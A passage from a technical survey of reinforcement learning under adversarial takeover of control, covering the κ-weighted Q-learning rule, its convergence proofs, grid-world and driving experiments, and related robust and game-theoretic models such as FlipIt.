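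For the second step, Klima and colleagues cite a theorem from Szepesvári and Littman (1996), *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*, which they describe too broadly as covering "any linear combination" of non-expansions. The claim holds if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The weights here, 1−κ and κ, are never negative and add up to exactly 1, so the proof stands. Without that condition, the claim can fail. For example, twice the maximum minus the minimum is 3 for the entries 1 and −1 but 0 for the entries 0 and 0, so changing each entry by 1 changes the result by 3. Littman and Szepesvári themselves list "fixed weighted averages".

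The proof also requires fixed weights. They may differ from state to state, as p(σ|s) does, but they must not depend on the entries. For example, if an adversary always acts when the action gap exceeds 50 and never acts otherwise, a state with entries 10 and −39 is worth 10, but a state with entries 10 and −41 is worth −41. Changing one entry by 2 changes the value by 51. The proof therefore doesn't cover an adversary that chooses when to act based on how much damage it can do.

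### From the operation T to the learning rule

The agent cannot apply T itself, since it sees only one successor state at a time and corrects one entry. Littman and Szepesvári closed this gap for a whole family of problems, which they called generalised Markov decision processes. The value equation of such a process is:

V(s) = ⊗ₐ [ R(s,a) + γ ⊕ V(s′) ]

R(s,a) is the expected reward. The symbol ⊗ stands for any rule that summarises the actions in a state, and ⊕ for any rule that summarises the successor states. For Q(κ), ⊕ is the average, as in Q-learning, and ⊗ is the κ-weighted average of the maximum and minimum.

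Their theorem concerns how each update changes the error. With step size α, the updated entry is 1−α times its old value plus α times the target. The target uses other entries that are still wrong, but the discount factor γ shrinks their errors, so they contribute at most γα times the largest error in the table. The target therefore brings in less error than it replaces. The remaining noise, from random rewards and successor states, averages out by a classical result of Robbins and Monro. For this step, it is enough to show that the noise would average out if the target already used the correct values.

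The theorem requires ⊗ to be a non-expansion that doesn't depend on the rewards or transition probabilities, and the rewards to have finite variance. The agent must keep updating every entry, with step sizes that have an infinite sum but whose squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/n at the nth update meets this requirement, but a constant 0.1 does not. Under these conditions, Q(κ) converges with probability 1 for any fixed κ. So does Expected SARSA(κ) with fixed ε, whose ⊗ is also a weighted average with fixed weights, taken over the maximum, the mean and the minimum, but it converges to a different table. At κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, its value for Ledge is about 3.5, compared with 8.9 for Q(κ). The two-agent versions also converge, whichever player moves last, because a minimum of maxima and a maximum of minima are both non-expansions.

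The proof holds only for γ < 1, but Klima and colleagues ran their grid-world experiments with γ = 1. Littman and Szepesvári mention an extension to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually ends the task, but a grid where an agent can walk back and forth forever doesn't meet that condition. The extension isn't necessary for Ledge and Plain, because every path ends within a few steps and the correct values propagate back from the end.

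Convergence does not guarantee that the resulting policy is a good defence because, as Klima and colleagues note, "optimal" in a generalised Markov decision process only means that the values satisfy the chosen equation. We can show that the policy is a good defence by recording in the state who has control. The agent's copy of a state is worth maxₐ Q(s,a), the adversary's copy is worth minₐ Q(s,a), and the next state is the adversary's copy with probability κ. The κ-rule is then exactly the value equation of a turn-based zero-sum game. So the agent's best policy against an adversary who plays perfectly is to take the action with the highest Q-value whenever it has control. Tessler and colleagues use the same model for simulated robots.

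### When κ or exploration fades away

A second theorem in the paper shows that if κ shrinks to zero during learning, Q(κ) converges to the ordinary action values, those of an agent that is always in control. At each step, the κ-rule's target is lower than Q-learning's by γκ times the action gap of the next state. The gap stays bounded because the rewards do, so the difference goes to zero with κ. Expected SARSA(κ) also requires exploration to fade, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

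The same comparison bounds the effect of a small, fixed κ on the values. If G is the largest action gap in the final table, no entry differs from its ordinary value by more than γκG/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, κ = 0.001 and G = 110, this bound is 0.99 points.

Klima and colleagues conjecture that Expected SARSA(κ) also converges when κ stays fixed and exploration fades, but they leave the proof open. Their proof for fixed κ doesn't apply, because ⊗ changes with every reduction of ε. But the lemma behind their second theorem appears to be enough, because it allows an additional error in each update if that error tends to zero. If we measure the distance to the final table of Q(κ) instead of the table of ordinary values, the κ-weighted average contributes at most γ times the current distance, by the non-expansion argument. Exploration adds at most γ(1−κ)ε times the difference between the best entry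 and the mean entry, and this term tends to zero with ε. The remaining conditions are the same as before.

### Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning

Chris Gaskett had already published this formula in 2003 in *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control*, with β in place of κ. Klima and colleagues call Q(κ) "comparable" to his method and present it as one example of their more general operator. They add the interpretation of the weight as a probability of losing control, the option of other controllers, and the proofs.

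According to Soffair and colleagues, Gaskett wanted the agent to favour areas where a poor action does little harm. García and Fernández list his work, alongside Heger's, among methods that judge a policy by its worst outcome. However, the formula does not fully protect against bad luck, because it takes the minimum over actions and not over chance events. A state with only one action has no gap between its best and worst actions, so it receives no penalty, however much its results vary.

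The two readings also lead to different ways of setting the weight. β measures how cautious the designer wants the agent to be, so no observation could show that it is wrong. A designer who tuned β by average reward in an environment without takeovers would set it below 0.019 in the Ledge and Plain example, because the agent then earns 10 instead of 8. κ is the probability that the adversary takes control, so an engineer can estimate it from records of faults and intrusions, set it higher for exposed states, and correct it when the records change.

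### Pessimism about estimates

Several well-known algorithms also put a minimum into the target, but they do so to counter overestimation rather than to model takeovers. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5. The error then spreads to earlier states through their targets.

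TD3 (Fujimoto et al., 2018) reduces this by training two neural networks, called critics, to estimate the action values and using the lower estimate. Soffair and colleagues object that this can produce the opposite error and discourage exploration. Their method, SQT, subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the critics, based on the standard deviation of their estimates averaged over the batch of past experiences from which the agent is currently learning.

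A third algorithm, known as BCQ, comes closest to the κ-rule in appearance. Soffair and colleagues give its target as:

r + γ maxₐ [ λ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′,a) + (1−λ) maxⱼ Qⱼ(s′,a) ]

This is also a weighted average of a minimum and a maximum, but both are taken over the critics j, and the agent still chooses the action.

The distinction affects whether the agent goes to Ledge. Suppose two critics have both learned the correct entries, 10 and −100. TD3 and BCQ then value Ledge at 10, SQT has no disagreement to penalise, and all three send the agent there at any κ. The κ-rule still deducts 110κ. Now suppose a new state has several equally harmless actions, and one critic values them all at 14 while the other values them all at 6. TD3 uses 6, but the κ-rule deducts nothing with either critic because there is no action gap. More experience removes the critics' disagreement, but Ledge remains just as dangerous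 if an adversary takes control there. SQT also applies the same penalty to every target in a batch, so its penalty cannot distinguish dangerous states from safe ones within that batch, whereas the action gap can.

Soffair and colleagues tested SQT on simulated walking, running, hopping and swimming robots, with five runs per method and no adversary. Adding SQT to TD7, a successor of TD3, raised a humanoid robot's score from 6,783.7 to 8,144.7. Adding it to TD3 made almost no difference for a two-legged walker, which scored 5,458.3 with SQT and 5,459.2 without. These scores come from the best point in each run. They suggest that SQT can improve learning, but the tests did not measure how it performs when someone else chooses the robot's actions.

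The two kinds of pessimism can still overlap in practice. In the example with two worthless actions, the lower estimate averages −0.5, so the κ-rule gives an average of 0.5 − κ and removes some of the overestimation by accident. If a κ-based agent learns faster than Q-learning where no attacks occur, this may be part of the reason.

An agent can also be pessimistic about which state it is in. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* starts from a form of pessimistic Q-learning in which an attacker falsifies the observation and the agent takes the minimum over all true states that could have produced it. The paper uses the full minimum instead of an average because the attacker can pick the worst of these states, and an average would also count the harmless ones. The κ-rule can use an average because chance, rather than the adversary, determines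 when a takeover happens.

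## Cliff walking and the puddle world: what agents trained for takeover do

An agent that learns with the κ-rule should avoid places where one bad action does great harm. Klima and colleagues tested this on small grids in two 2018 workshop papers and a 2019 conference paper. The agent walks from a start to a goal, losing 1 point per step and many more if it enters a forbidden cell. Short routes pass close to forbidden cells, and safer ones often take more steps.

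In cliff walking, a standard exercise, a single agent walks beside a cliff, and a fall sends it back to the start. In the puddle grids, two agents steer one robot, with one controlling its vertical movement and the other its horizontal movement. As in the two-agent rule above, an attack captures each agent with probability κ/2 and changes only the movement that agent controls.

| | 10×10 puddle grid (2018) | 6×6 puddle grid (2018) | Cliff walking and puddle world (2019) |
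|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a forbidden cell | −1,000 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Training episodes | 50,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Test episodes with attacks | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Attack probability per step | 0.001 to 0.9 | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.001 to 0.2 |

The agents trained without attacks in episodes, each a single attempt at the task, and κ matched the attack probability they would later face. The baselines were Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, and every method explored with ε = 0.1.

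### Longer routes and safer ones

In the 10×10 grid, the robot can stay, move right, move down or move diagonally. Klima and colleagues found that Q(κ) learned a 10-step path at κ = 0, and that the path grew to 13 steps at κ = 0.01, 15 at κ = 0.1 and 16 at κ = 0.3. The robot can never move left or up, so no attack can push it into a puddle it has already passed. The learned policy kept clear of the left side of each puddle but passed close to the right side, even at high κ.

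The robot in the 6×6 grid can move in all four directions and can also jump two cells to the right. Klima and colleagues found that Q-learning took a six-step path, as did Q(κ) at κ = 0.001 and 0.01, while Q(κ) at κ = 0.1 took eight steps. The six-step path that Q(κ) learned ran farther from the puddles than Q-learning's. Q-learning assigns the same value to all six-step paths that avoid the puddles, but even a very small κ gives a higher value to those with more room.

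A rough calculation may explain why the path became longer only at κ = 0.1. If capturing one particular partner would send the robot into a puddle, the expected loss for each step in that position is about 1,000 × κ/2, or 5 points at κ = 0.01. Two extra steps lose only 2 points, so the six-step path probably already avoided most such positions. If the attacker can reach a puddle only with two such captures in a row, the expected loss is about 1,000 × (κ/2)². That is 0.025 points at κ = 0.01 but 2.5 at κ = 0.1, which is more than the robot loses by taking a two-step detour.

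### Results under attack

In the 10×10 grid, Q(κ) earned the highest reward at every attack probability, and Expected SARSA(κ) also beat all three baselines. At an attack probability of 0.001, Q(κ) entered puddles more often than some of the baselines but still earned more. The rule should produce this behavior, because at that probability an exposed step lowers the expected reward by about half a point, which is less than an extra step does.

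In the 6×6 grid, Q(κ) again did much better than Q-learning, while Expected SARSA(κ) did at least as well as Expected SARSA. Both κ methods easily beat SARSA, but this means little because SARSA had not settled on a policy, so Expected SARSA is the more informative baseline. SARSA's errors were still large after 300,000 episodes, which Klima and colleagues attribute mainly to constant exploration and noisy targets.

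In cliff walking, the κ methods had no clear lead over Expected SARSA. Klima and colleagues report that at some attack probabilities they did no better than Expected SARSA or SARSA, and explain that the grid offers few safe paths that avoid losing much reward. Expected SARSA's own exploration also keeps it away from the edge, as it did from Ledge. The usual version of the task has four actions, so at ε = 0.1 an agent walking along the edge accidentally steps off the cliff 2.5% of the time. Each step along the edge therefore loses at least 2.5 points on average, while walking one row higher adds only 2 steps to the trip.

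The same paper's puddle world has more routes, and Q(κ) did best there at every attack probability tested. At κ = 0.001, its path was as long as Q-learning's but farther from the puddles, as in the 6×6 grid.

Klima and colleagues also measured how much reward the agents collected while learning, in three versions of each task: one without disturbances, one with 10% random actions, and one with 10% attacks. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ methods collected more reward than the baselines, especially under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and at least matched Expected SARSA.

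A cautious agent can lose less during its first attempts and still need longer to find its final route. The early lead can therefore be consistent with the result from the 10×10 grid, where Q-learning and Q(κ) improved more slowly than the on-policy methods. In that test, each policy was attacked only after it had been trained for 1,000 to 10,000 episodes and then frozen.

All three papers present the rewards mostly as curves, which makes it easier to rank the methods than to estimate the gains precisely. The grids are also small enough for a table to hold every action value. These early experiments show that the rule changes behaviour as intended, but they don't show how it would perform on a power grid.

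### When the assumed κ is wrong

Klima and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong estimate by training agents with a fixed κ and varying the true attack probability. In both 2018 grids, Q(κ) with κ = 0.01 beat the baselines up to an attack probability of 0.05, five times the assumed value, but lost its lead at 0.1. With κ = 0.1, it beat the baselines at 0.1 and 0.2 but was not the best choice when attacks were rarer.

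The 2019 results look more favourable. With κ fixed at 0.1, the κ methods beat every baseline in the puddle world and performed about as well as SARSA in cliff walking. However, Klima and colleagues deliberately chose fairly high attack probabilities, around 0.1, so they did not test the very rare attacks for which κ = 0.1 had been too cautious in 2018.

Setting κ too high lowers the reward only slightly in the 10×10 grid. The path for κ = 0.1 is 2 steps longer than the one for κ = 0.01, so an agent that overestimates the risk tenfold loses 2 points on a run without attacks. Entering one puddle loses as many points as the overestimate does over 500 such runs. But because the overestimate lowers the reward on every run, a baseline with a shorter path can earn more than the κ agent when attacks are very rare.

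### Two partners, one of them captured

The 2019 formula for two agents lets the partner answer an attack, although the paper describes an attacker who moves last. The 2018 papers instead assume that the partner keeps to the plan. If a₁* and a₂* are the pair of actions with the highest entry in the shared table, then:

V(s) = (1−κ) Q(a₁*,a₂*) + (κ/2) min over a₁ of Q(a₁,a₂*) + (κ/2) min over a₂ of Q(a₁*,a₂)

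Expected SARSA(κ) has the same formula in 2018 and 2019, with an average over the partner's actual policy.

A small table of action values shows how much the choice matters. The attacker controls the rows and the partner controls the columns.

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Captured agent goes up | 10 | 5 |
| Captured agent goes down | 0 | 6 |

The plan is for one agent to go up and its partner to go left, which earns the pair 10 points. If an attacker controls the first agent and the partner keeps to the plan, the attacker goes down and the pair gets 0. If the partner sees the attacker's move first, it goes left when the attacker goes up and right when the attacker goes down. The attacker's best choice is then down, which gives the pair 6 points, the value in the 2019 formula. If the attacker instead moves last, the partner's safest choice is right, which guarantees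 5 points.

The partner can do slightly better if the attacker cannot see its choice. By going left with probability 1/11 and right otherwise, it guarantees an average of 5.45. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, prove a general result for teams in which captured members overwrite their part of a joint plan. The team has an optimal policy without random choices if the attackers see the planned action before choosing their own, but it may need to randomise if they cannot. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for components that fail in arbitrary or hostile ways while appearing to work.)

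Which value is right also depends on whether the partner notices the capture. A partner that cannot tell must choose one action for both cases. Suppose the attacker can capture only the row agent, with probability κ. Planning up and left is worth 10(1−κ), while planning down and right is worth 6(1−κ) + 5κ = 6 − κ. The first plan is better below κ = 4/9, so when attacks are rare, an unaware partner should accept the value of 0 under capture. The 2018 rule describes this case correctly, but it would miss the change of plan above 4/9 because it picks the planned actions without considering the attack.

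Under the 2018 rule, however, a tiny change in one entry can cause a large change in the state's value. If the entry for up and right rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the plan switches from left to right, and the worst result of capturing the row agent jumps from 0 to 6. The rule is therefore not a non-expansion, so the 2019 convergence proof does not cover it. The 2019 formula avoids the jump.

In the 6×6 grid, Klima and colleagues also tested partners that do not communicate. Each keeps its own table and predicts that the other will take the action it has taken most often before. Since the tables may differ, neither can work out what an attacker would do with the other, so each agent prepares only for its own capture:

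V(s) = (1−κ/2) max over a₁ of Q(a₁,â₂) + (κ/2) min over a₁ of Q(a₁,â₂)

Here â₂ is the predicted action. The rule leaves out half of the risk, yet Q(κ) did better than Q-learning. It was more sensitive to the choice of κ. With κ fixed at 0.01, both κ methods only matched Expected SARSA, but at 0.1 Expected SARSA(κ) beat all the baselines.

### Attackers from another learner's table

In these experiments the attacker picks the action with the lowest value in the learner's own table, so each method faced a different attacker. Q-learning computes its values as if the agent will keep control after the attack, so an attacker using them overlooks harm that takes two captures. The values in Q(κ)'s table include that harm. Q-learning may therefore have faced the weaker attacker, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of the κ-rule. However, no method faced an opponent trained specifically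 to defeat it, as Littman's soccer agents did.

In *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), two of whom had worked on the earlier papers, tested each policy against attackers built from several learners' tables. They also let the attacker choose its victim instead of striking every agent with equal probability. For each possible group of captured agents, their algorithm, RoM-Q, finds the best randomized policy for the remaining agents, then uses the lowest of the resulting values. In the example above, capturing the row agent would give 5.45. The target does not include κ, so RoM-Q prepares for an attack at every step.

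The test was a network of two computers that receive tasks at random. Each can hold three tasks, and an overflow brings a penalty of 100 points. Processing a task or passing it to the other machine also reduces the reward, so Q-learning let both machines fill almost to capacity. Without attacks, Q-learning earned slightly more reward than RoM-Q, but its reward fell sharply once the attack probability exceeded 0.1. RoM-Q processed tasks early and earned the most against all three types of attacker. Nisioti and colleagues compared it with Q-learning and minimax-Q but not with Q(κ), so the gain from modelling the choice of victim remains unknown. RoM-Q also has to solve a separate linear program for every possible group of victims, which requires a lot of computation in larger teams.

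### Finding out which teammate is captured

When a capture lasts for a whole episode, the other agents can work out from behaviour which agent has been captured. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, gave each agent a neural network that estimates from past observations which teammate is hostile. The agent can then cooperate with the others and guard against the one it suspects. Without such estimates, an agent has to choose a compromise policy that allows for any of its teammates being hostile.

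They tested the method on a matrix game, a food-gathering task and a battle in the game StarCraft II. They trained a new attacker against each frozen policy, which is a harder test than using an attacker taken from the learner's own table. The method did about as well as a version that was told who the traitor was. Its reward, averaged over several kinds of attack and failure, was 25.45% above the baselines in StarCraft and just under 6% above them in the other two tasks. In one battle, agents trained without the estimates mistook a captured soldier's advance for help. Two of them fell back, and the enemy immediately destroyed a badly damaged ally.

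Li and colleagues prove that the estimates are at least as good as a fixed compromise in the long run, once the agents have identified the traitor. They have less time to do so when the attack moves from one agent to another. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained teams against a second learner that decides which agent fails and when. Their method performed about as well as Li's when the same agent was at risk throughout, and better when any agent could fail at any step, though they averaged over only three runs per method. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* covers attacks on any group up to a given size and proves that an equilibrium exists even when the agents have different rewards.

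A captured agent can also keep its team from learning how much harm it could do by acting as planned. Sun and Wang study a team that sees its planned actions, the rewards and the next states, but not the actions its members actually carry out. In the example above, a captured agent that always goes up as planned earns the team 10 points every time, so the record looks the same whether going down would bring 0 or 10. Sun and Wang prove that no learning algorithm can overcome this in general. They construct two problems, with rewards between 0 and 1, that produce identical records. In at least one of them, the learned policies fall short of the best guaranteed reward by at least half a point per episode on average, however long the team learns. The agents in the grid experiments avoided this problem because they tried the harmful actions themselves during training and saw the results.

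## Takeovers that last, are timed or are contested

In the grid experiments, the controller was chosen at random at every step, so most attacks ended after one move. A real intruder may keep control until someone notices, or wait to take over until it can do the most harm. It may also have to compete with the agent for control. Each of these possibilities changes the value of the next state.

### Control that lasts

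Klima and colleagues allow for lasting attacks in principle in their two 2018 workshop papers. In one, they let the next controller depend on the state, the action and the current controller, but their learning rule weights the possible next controllers by probabilities that don't depend on the current one. In the other, they explicitly assume that the current controller makes no difference to who controls the next state.

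To let control last, suppose that the adversary takes control from the agent with probability κ per step, and that the agent regains it with probability δ per step. A takeover then lasts 1/δ steps on average. Each state now has two values, one for each controller:

V_agent(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γ( (1−κ) V_agent(s′) + κ V_adv(s′) ) ]

V_adv(s) = minₐ E[ r + γ( δ V_agent(s′) + (1−δ) V_adv(s′) ) ]

The agent maximises and the adversary minimises, but both take V_agent and V_adv into account because control may switch before the next action. If control has no memory, the probability that the adversary acts next is the same whoever acts now, so δ = 1−κ. The expressions in the two brackets are then the same, and both controllers can use one table of action values. In each state, V_agent is the largest action value and V_adv is the smallest. Averaging them with weights 1−κ and κ recovers the κ-operator.

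When δ differs from 1−κ, the agent needs two tables, but it can learn both from the same experience. After each step, it corrects the entry for that action in each table. The two updates use the same reward and successor state and differ only in their weights. If the designer supplies κ and δ, the agent can train without takeovers. It also doesn't have to detect them later, because its choice matters only when it has control, and then the first table applies. The values converge for the same reason as before, since the two equations describe a turn-based game with two copies of every state.

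An attacker with some other aim needs a table based on its own policy μ. Klima and colleagues propose to learn this table from the agent's experience too, by multiplying each correction by μ(a|s)/π(a|s), the attacker's probability of the action divided by the agent's. This technique, called importance sampling, gives more weight to actions that the attacker is more likely to take than the agent. They also suggest treating lasting attacks as "malicious options", which are options that the agent cannot refuse. An option is a course of action that runs for several steps, with its own rules for when it can start and when it ends.

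When control lasts, the agent should stop at Gate at a lower κ. When control did not persist from step to step, the agent could go on to Start until κ reached 0.159, because the worst outcome required two independent takeovers. With δ = 0.1, an adversary that has control at Start keeps it for the next step with probability 0.9. Start is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 under the adversary's control, and the agent should stop at Gate once κ exceeds about 0.03.

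### A corridor beside a cliff

Suppose the agent has to walk ten steps along a cliff. At κ = 0.01, the chance of at least one takeover on the way is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the agent walks right beside the edge, the adversary needs only one step to push it over, so the length of the takeover makes no difference. If the agent walks one row farther from the edge, the adversary needs two consecutive steps, and the length matters a great deal.

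| Chance of a fall in ten steps, κ = 0.01 | Control drawn afresh each step | Takeovers last ten steps on average (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the edge | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| One row farther away | 0.1% | 7.8% |

If a fall loses 100 points and the farther row takes two extra steps at 1 point each, an agent facing brief takeovers should move to the farther row, where it loses about 2.1 points on average instead of 9.6. An agent facing lasting takeovers would lose about 9.8 points there, slightly more than beside the edge, so it should stay beside the edge unless it can find a route from which the adversary cannot reach the cliff. Widening the margin reduces the risk only slowly, because even when the adversary needs five steps to reach the edge, about two takeovers in three last long enough to get there.

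The designer therefore has to estimate how often takeovers begin and how long they last. The share of time a system spends under attack is a poor substitute for these two numbers. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the adversary has control about 9% of the time in the long run. Using 9% in the memoryless rule would give a 61% chance of at least one takeover in the corridor, more than six times the true figure.

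### A few takeovers at the worst moments

Chance decided the timing in all these cases. An adversary that can choose when to strike may need only one takeover. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) allows the model of the environment to be wrong on at most a fixed number of steps, which an imaginary opponent picks. Mannor, Mebel and Xu wanted a compromise between ignoring errors and assuming the worst everywhere, which they considered too cautious.

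Let V_k(s) be the value of state s when the adversary has k takeovers left. In the model of Mannor and colleagues, the agent picks an action first, and the opponent then decides whether to use up a deviation. If a deviation means replacing the agent's action, this gives:

V_k(s) = maxₐ min{ E[r + γV_k(s′)] after a, min over b of E[r + γV_{k−1}(s′)] after b }

The adversary's replacement b doesn't depend on what the agent chose, so the maximum can move inside the braces:

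V_k(s) = min{ maxₐ E[r + γV_k(s′)], minₐ E[r + γV_{k−1}(s′)] }

The first term is the value if the adversary waits, and the second is the value if it strikes now. The adversary picks the lower. V₀ is the ordinary value without an adversary, so the agent can compute V₀ first, then V₁, and so on. It also follows that the adversary gains nothing from seeing the agent's choice before deciding whether to strike.

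For Gate, Start, Ledge and Plain, the values are:

| Takeovers left | Ledge | Plain | Start | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −100 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −100 | 4 | −100 | 4 |
| 3 | −100 | 4 | −100 | −100 |

With one takeover, the adversary should not act at Start, because sending the agent to Plain would leave it safe to collect 8. By waiting, the adversary holds the agent to 4. The agent should therefore stop at Gate and take 5. With two takeovers, the adversary can use the first to make the agent go on from Gate and the second to pick the worse action at Plain. With three, it can force the agent to the −100.

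A single well-timed takeover can thus do more harm than frequent random ones, which still left Start worth 6.74 at κ = 0.1. If the number of takeovers is unlimited, the adversary takes control whenever it can gain by doing so, and the values become those of an agent that never has control.

The earlier convergence proof also applies to this adversary. The value has no jump because the adversary switches between waiting and striking exactly where the two are worth the same. The proof did not cover an adversary that strikes whenever the action gap exceeds a threshold. A learning agent can keep one table for each number of remaining takeovers and update all of them after every step, again without experiencing a takeover.

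### What the agent has to know

The best action depends on how many takeovers the adversary has left. At Start the agent should choose Plain if one remains and Ledge if none does, so it has to notice when the adversary has used one. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) stresses that this is a strong assumption. An agent that sees only states can be sure of a deviation only if it reaches a state that was impossible under the normal model. Mannor and colleagues give two situations in which the assumption is reasonable. Something other than the state may reveal the deviation, as when a helicopter pilot sees the storm, or the results may be so unusual that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

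If the agent does notice takeovers, it needs to remember only how many remain, not the whole history. Tracking this count multiplies the number of states by the number of possible counts. Grand-Clément describes a broader class of models, called k-rectangular, in which everything the agent has observed about the adversary's choices reduces to at most k cases. A limit of K takeovers gives K+1 cases. The solution method for the broader class works only for tasks of fixed length in which the agent never returns to a state.

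Mannor and colleagues also study an opponent that must choose in advance which states will deviate, while the agent cannot see whether they have. Planning against this opponent is harder, although it is weaker. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even when each state's uncertainty is a line between two possibilities, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If only the rewards can deviate, however, the problem is tractable under mild conditions.

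To choose the number of takeovers, the designer can start from their probability. If they occur independently and m is the expected number, Mannor and colleagues show that the actual number exceeds the following limit with probability at most p:

m + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/p)

At κ = 0.01, a run of 1,000 steps has 10 takeovers on average, and the limit for p = 0.05 is 18.8. A policy that allows for 18 takeovers therefore covers at least 95% of runs. This guarantee does not hold when takeovers last several steps, because those steps are not independent and one long attack can use up all 18.

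Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. It can hold 20 items and normally gets about 10 customers a day, but on some days a rush of 20 arrives at once. The shop pays for unsold items in storage and for customers it turns away. The researchers ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of three rush probabilities. A policy that allowed for roughly the expected number of rushes earned about as much as the best policy for a planner who knew the probability. Policies that allowed for no rushes, or for one every day, earned less. The test shows that a moderate allowance avoids needless caution when rushes come at random, but it did not include an opponent that timed them.

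### A driver who loses the wheel every eleventh step

Takeovers can also follow a fixed schedule. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a driver in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and let an adversary take full control of the car for one step after every ten of the driver's. Both chose from the same nine combinations of steering and speed. When the adversary acts next, the driver's target is:

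r₁ + γr₂ + γ² maxₐ Q(s₃,a)

Here r₂ is the reward from the adversary's step, and s₃ is the state in which the driver regains control. The driver therefore learns from takeovers that actually happen, whereas Q(κ) uses only hypothetical ones.

Pan and colleagues trained the driver without the adversary for the first 550,000 steps. When they introduced the adversary too early, the driver never earned any reward. Normal driving earned small rewards for progress along the track, and the reward was −2.5 if the car was damaged or got stuck.

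The method also made the driver avoid uncertainty. Ten value estimates shared most of one neural network but were trained on different samples of the experience. The driver subtracted a tenth of the variance among the estimates from each action's value, and the adversary added a tenth. This steered the driver towards actions with more predictable results and the adversary towards less predictable ones.

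The table gives the average penalty per episode for crashes and getting stuck, using each method's best results. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | No interference | One random action after every ten | One adversarial action after every ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no interference | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten estimates, no interference | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten estimates, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
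| Ten estimates, random actions, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten estimates, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten estimates, adversary, variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Under attack, the full method reduced the penalty from 4.0 to 0.1. Training against an adversary without the variance terms reduced it only to 1.0, and training with random actions and the variance penalty reduced it only to 2.0. Training against takeovers also helped when none occurred, which suggests that the ordinary driver had been taking unnecessary risks.

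Random actions did less harm because a crash usually takes several deliberate moves in the same direction. An adversary that acts only every eleventh step needs several moves to cause a crash, and the driver has ten steps after each one to correct the car. A takeover of ten consecutive steps would be a much harder test. The results also come from one track, and Pan and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against each finished driver, which Littman did in soccer.

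### When a coin or an auction decides who moves

In the models so far, the agent cannot influence who gets control. Mathematicians have studied games in which the players compete for each move. In the simplest version, a random-turn game, a coin toss still decides who moves. Yuval Peres and co-authors analysed one such game, tug-of-war, in which two players try to move a token to opposite goals and the winner of each toss moves it.

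With a fair coin, each position's value is the average of the values of its best and worst neighbours, so the value equation is the κ-operator at κ = ½. On a line of ten steps, a token that is i steps from the adversary's goal reaches the agent's goal first with probability i/10. A biased coin has a large effect because the favoured player's advantage accumulates over many tosses. An agent that wins 60% of the tosses wins the game 88% of the time when the token starts in the middle of the line.

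In a bidding game, the players bid money for each move instead of tossing a coin. In the version called a Richman game, the higher bidder pays the other player. The outcome depends on the agent's share of all the money. Each position has a threshold R, which is 0 at the agent's goal, 1 at the adversary's, and everywhere else the average of the lowest and highest thresholds among its neighbours. On the line of ten steps, R is 0.3 when the agent is three steps from its goal, the average of the neighbouring thresholds 0.2 and 0.4.

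Suppose the agent holds slightly more than 30% of the money there and bids 10%. If it wins the auction, it moves closer to its goal and still holds more than 20%. If it loses, the adversary has to pay it at least 10%, so it holds more than 40% at the next position. Either way, the agent stays above the threshold for its new position. The adversary can therefore never reach its own goal, where the agent would have to hold more than all the money to be above the threshold. If a fair coin decided each move instead of an auction, the agent would win from this position with probability 0.7, which is 1 − R. The closer the agent is to losing, the larger the share of the money it needs and the lower its chance of winning with the coin.

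### Seizing control at a price

In computer security, seizing control usually takes effort, and so does preventing it. FlipIt models this as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for a shared resource, such as a virtual machine, that either can seize in secret. In *FlipDyn*, Banik and Bopardikar (2022) observe that the payoff in most versions of FlipIt stays the same over time. They replace the resource with a physical system whose state changes over time depending on who controls it.

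At each step, both players choose whether to make a takeover move. If only one does, that player gets or keeps control. If both do, the moves cancel and control stays where it was. A move costs the agent d and the adversary a. The agent wants to keep costs low. Let Δ be the amount by which future costs rise if the adversary has control next instead of the agent.

Banik and Bopardikar (2023), in *FlipDyn with Control*, solve the game exactly for given control policies. When the agent has control, the solution has three cases:

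| Stakes | Agent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Δ is at most a | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Δ is above a but at most d | Does nothing | Takes control |
| Δ is above both a and d | Defends with probability 1 − a/Δ | Attacks with probability d/Δ |

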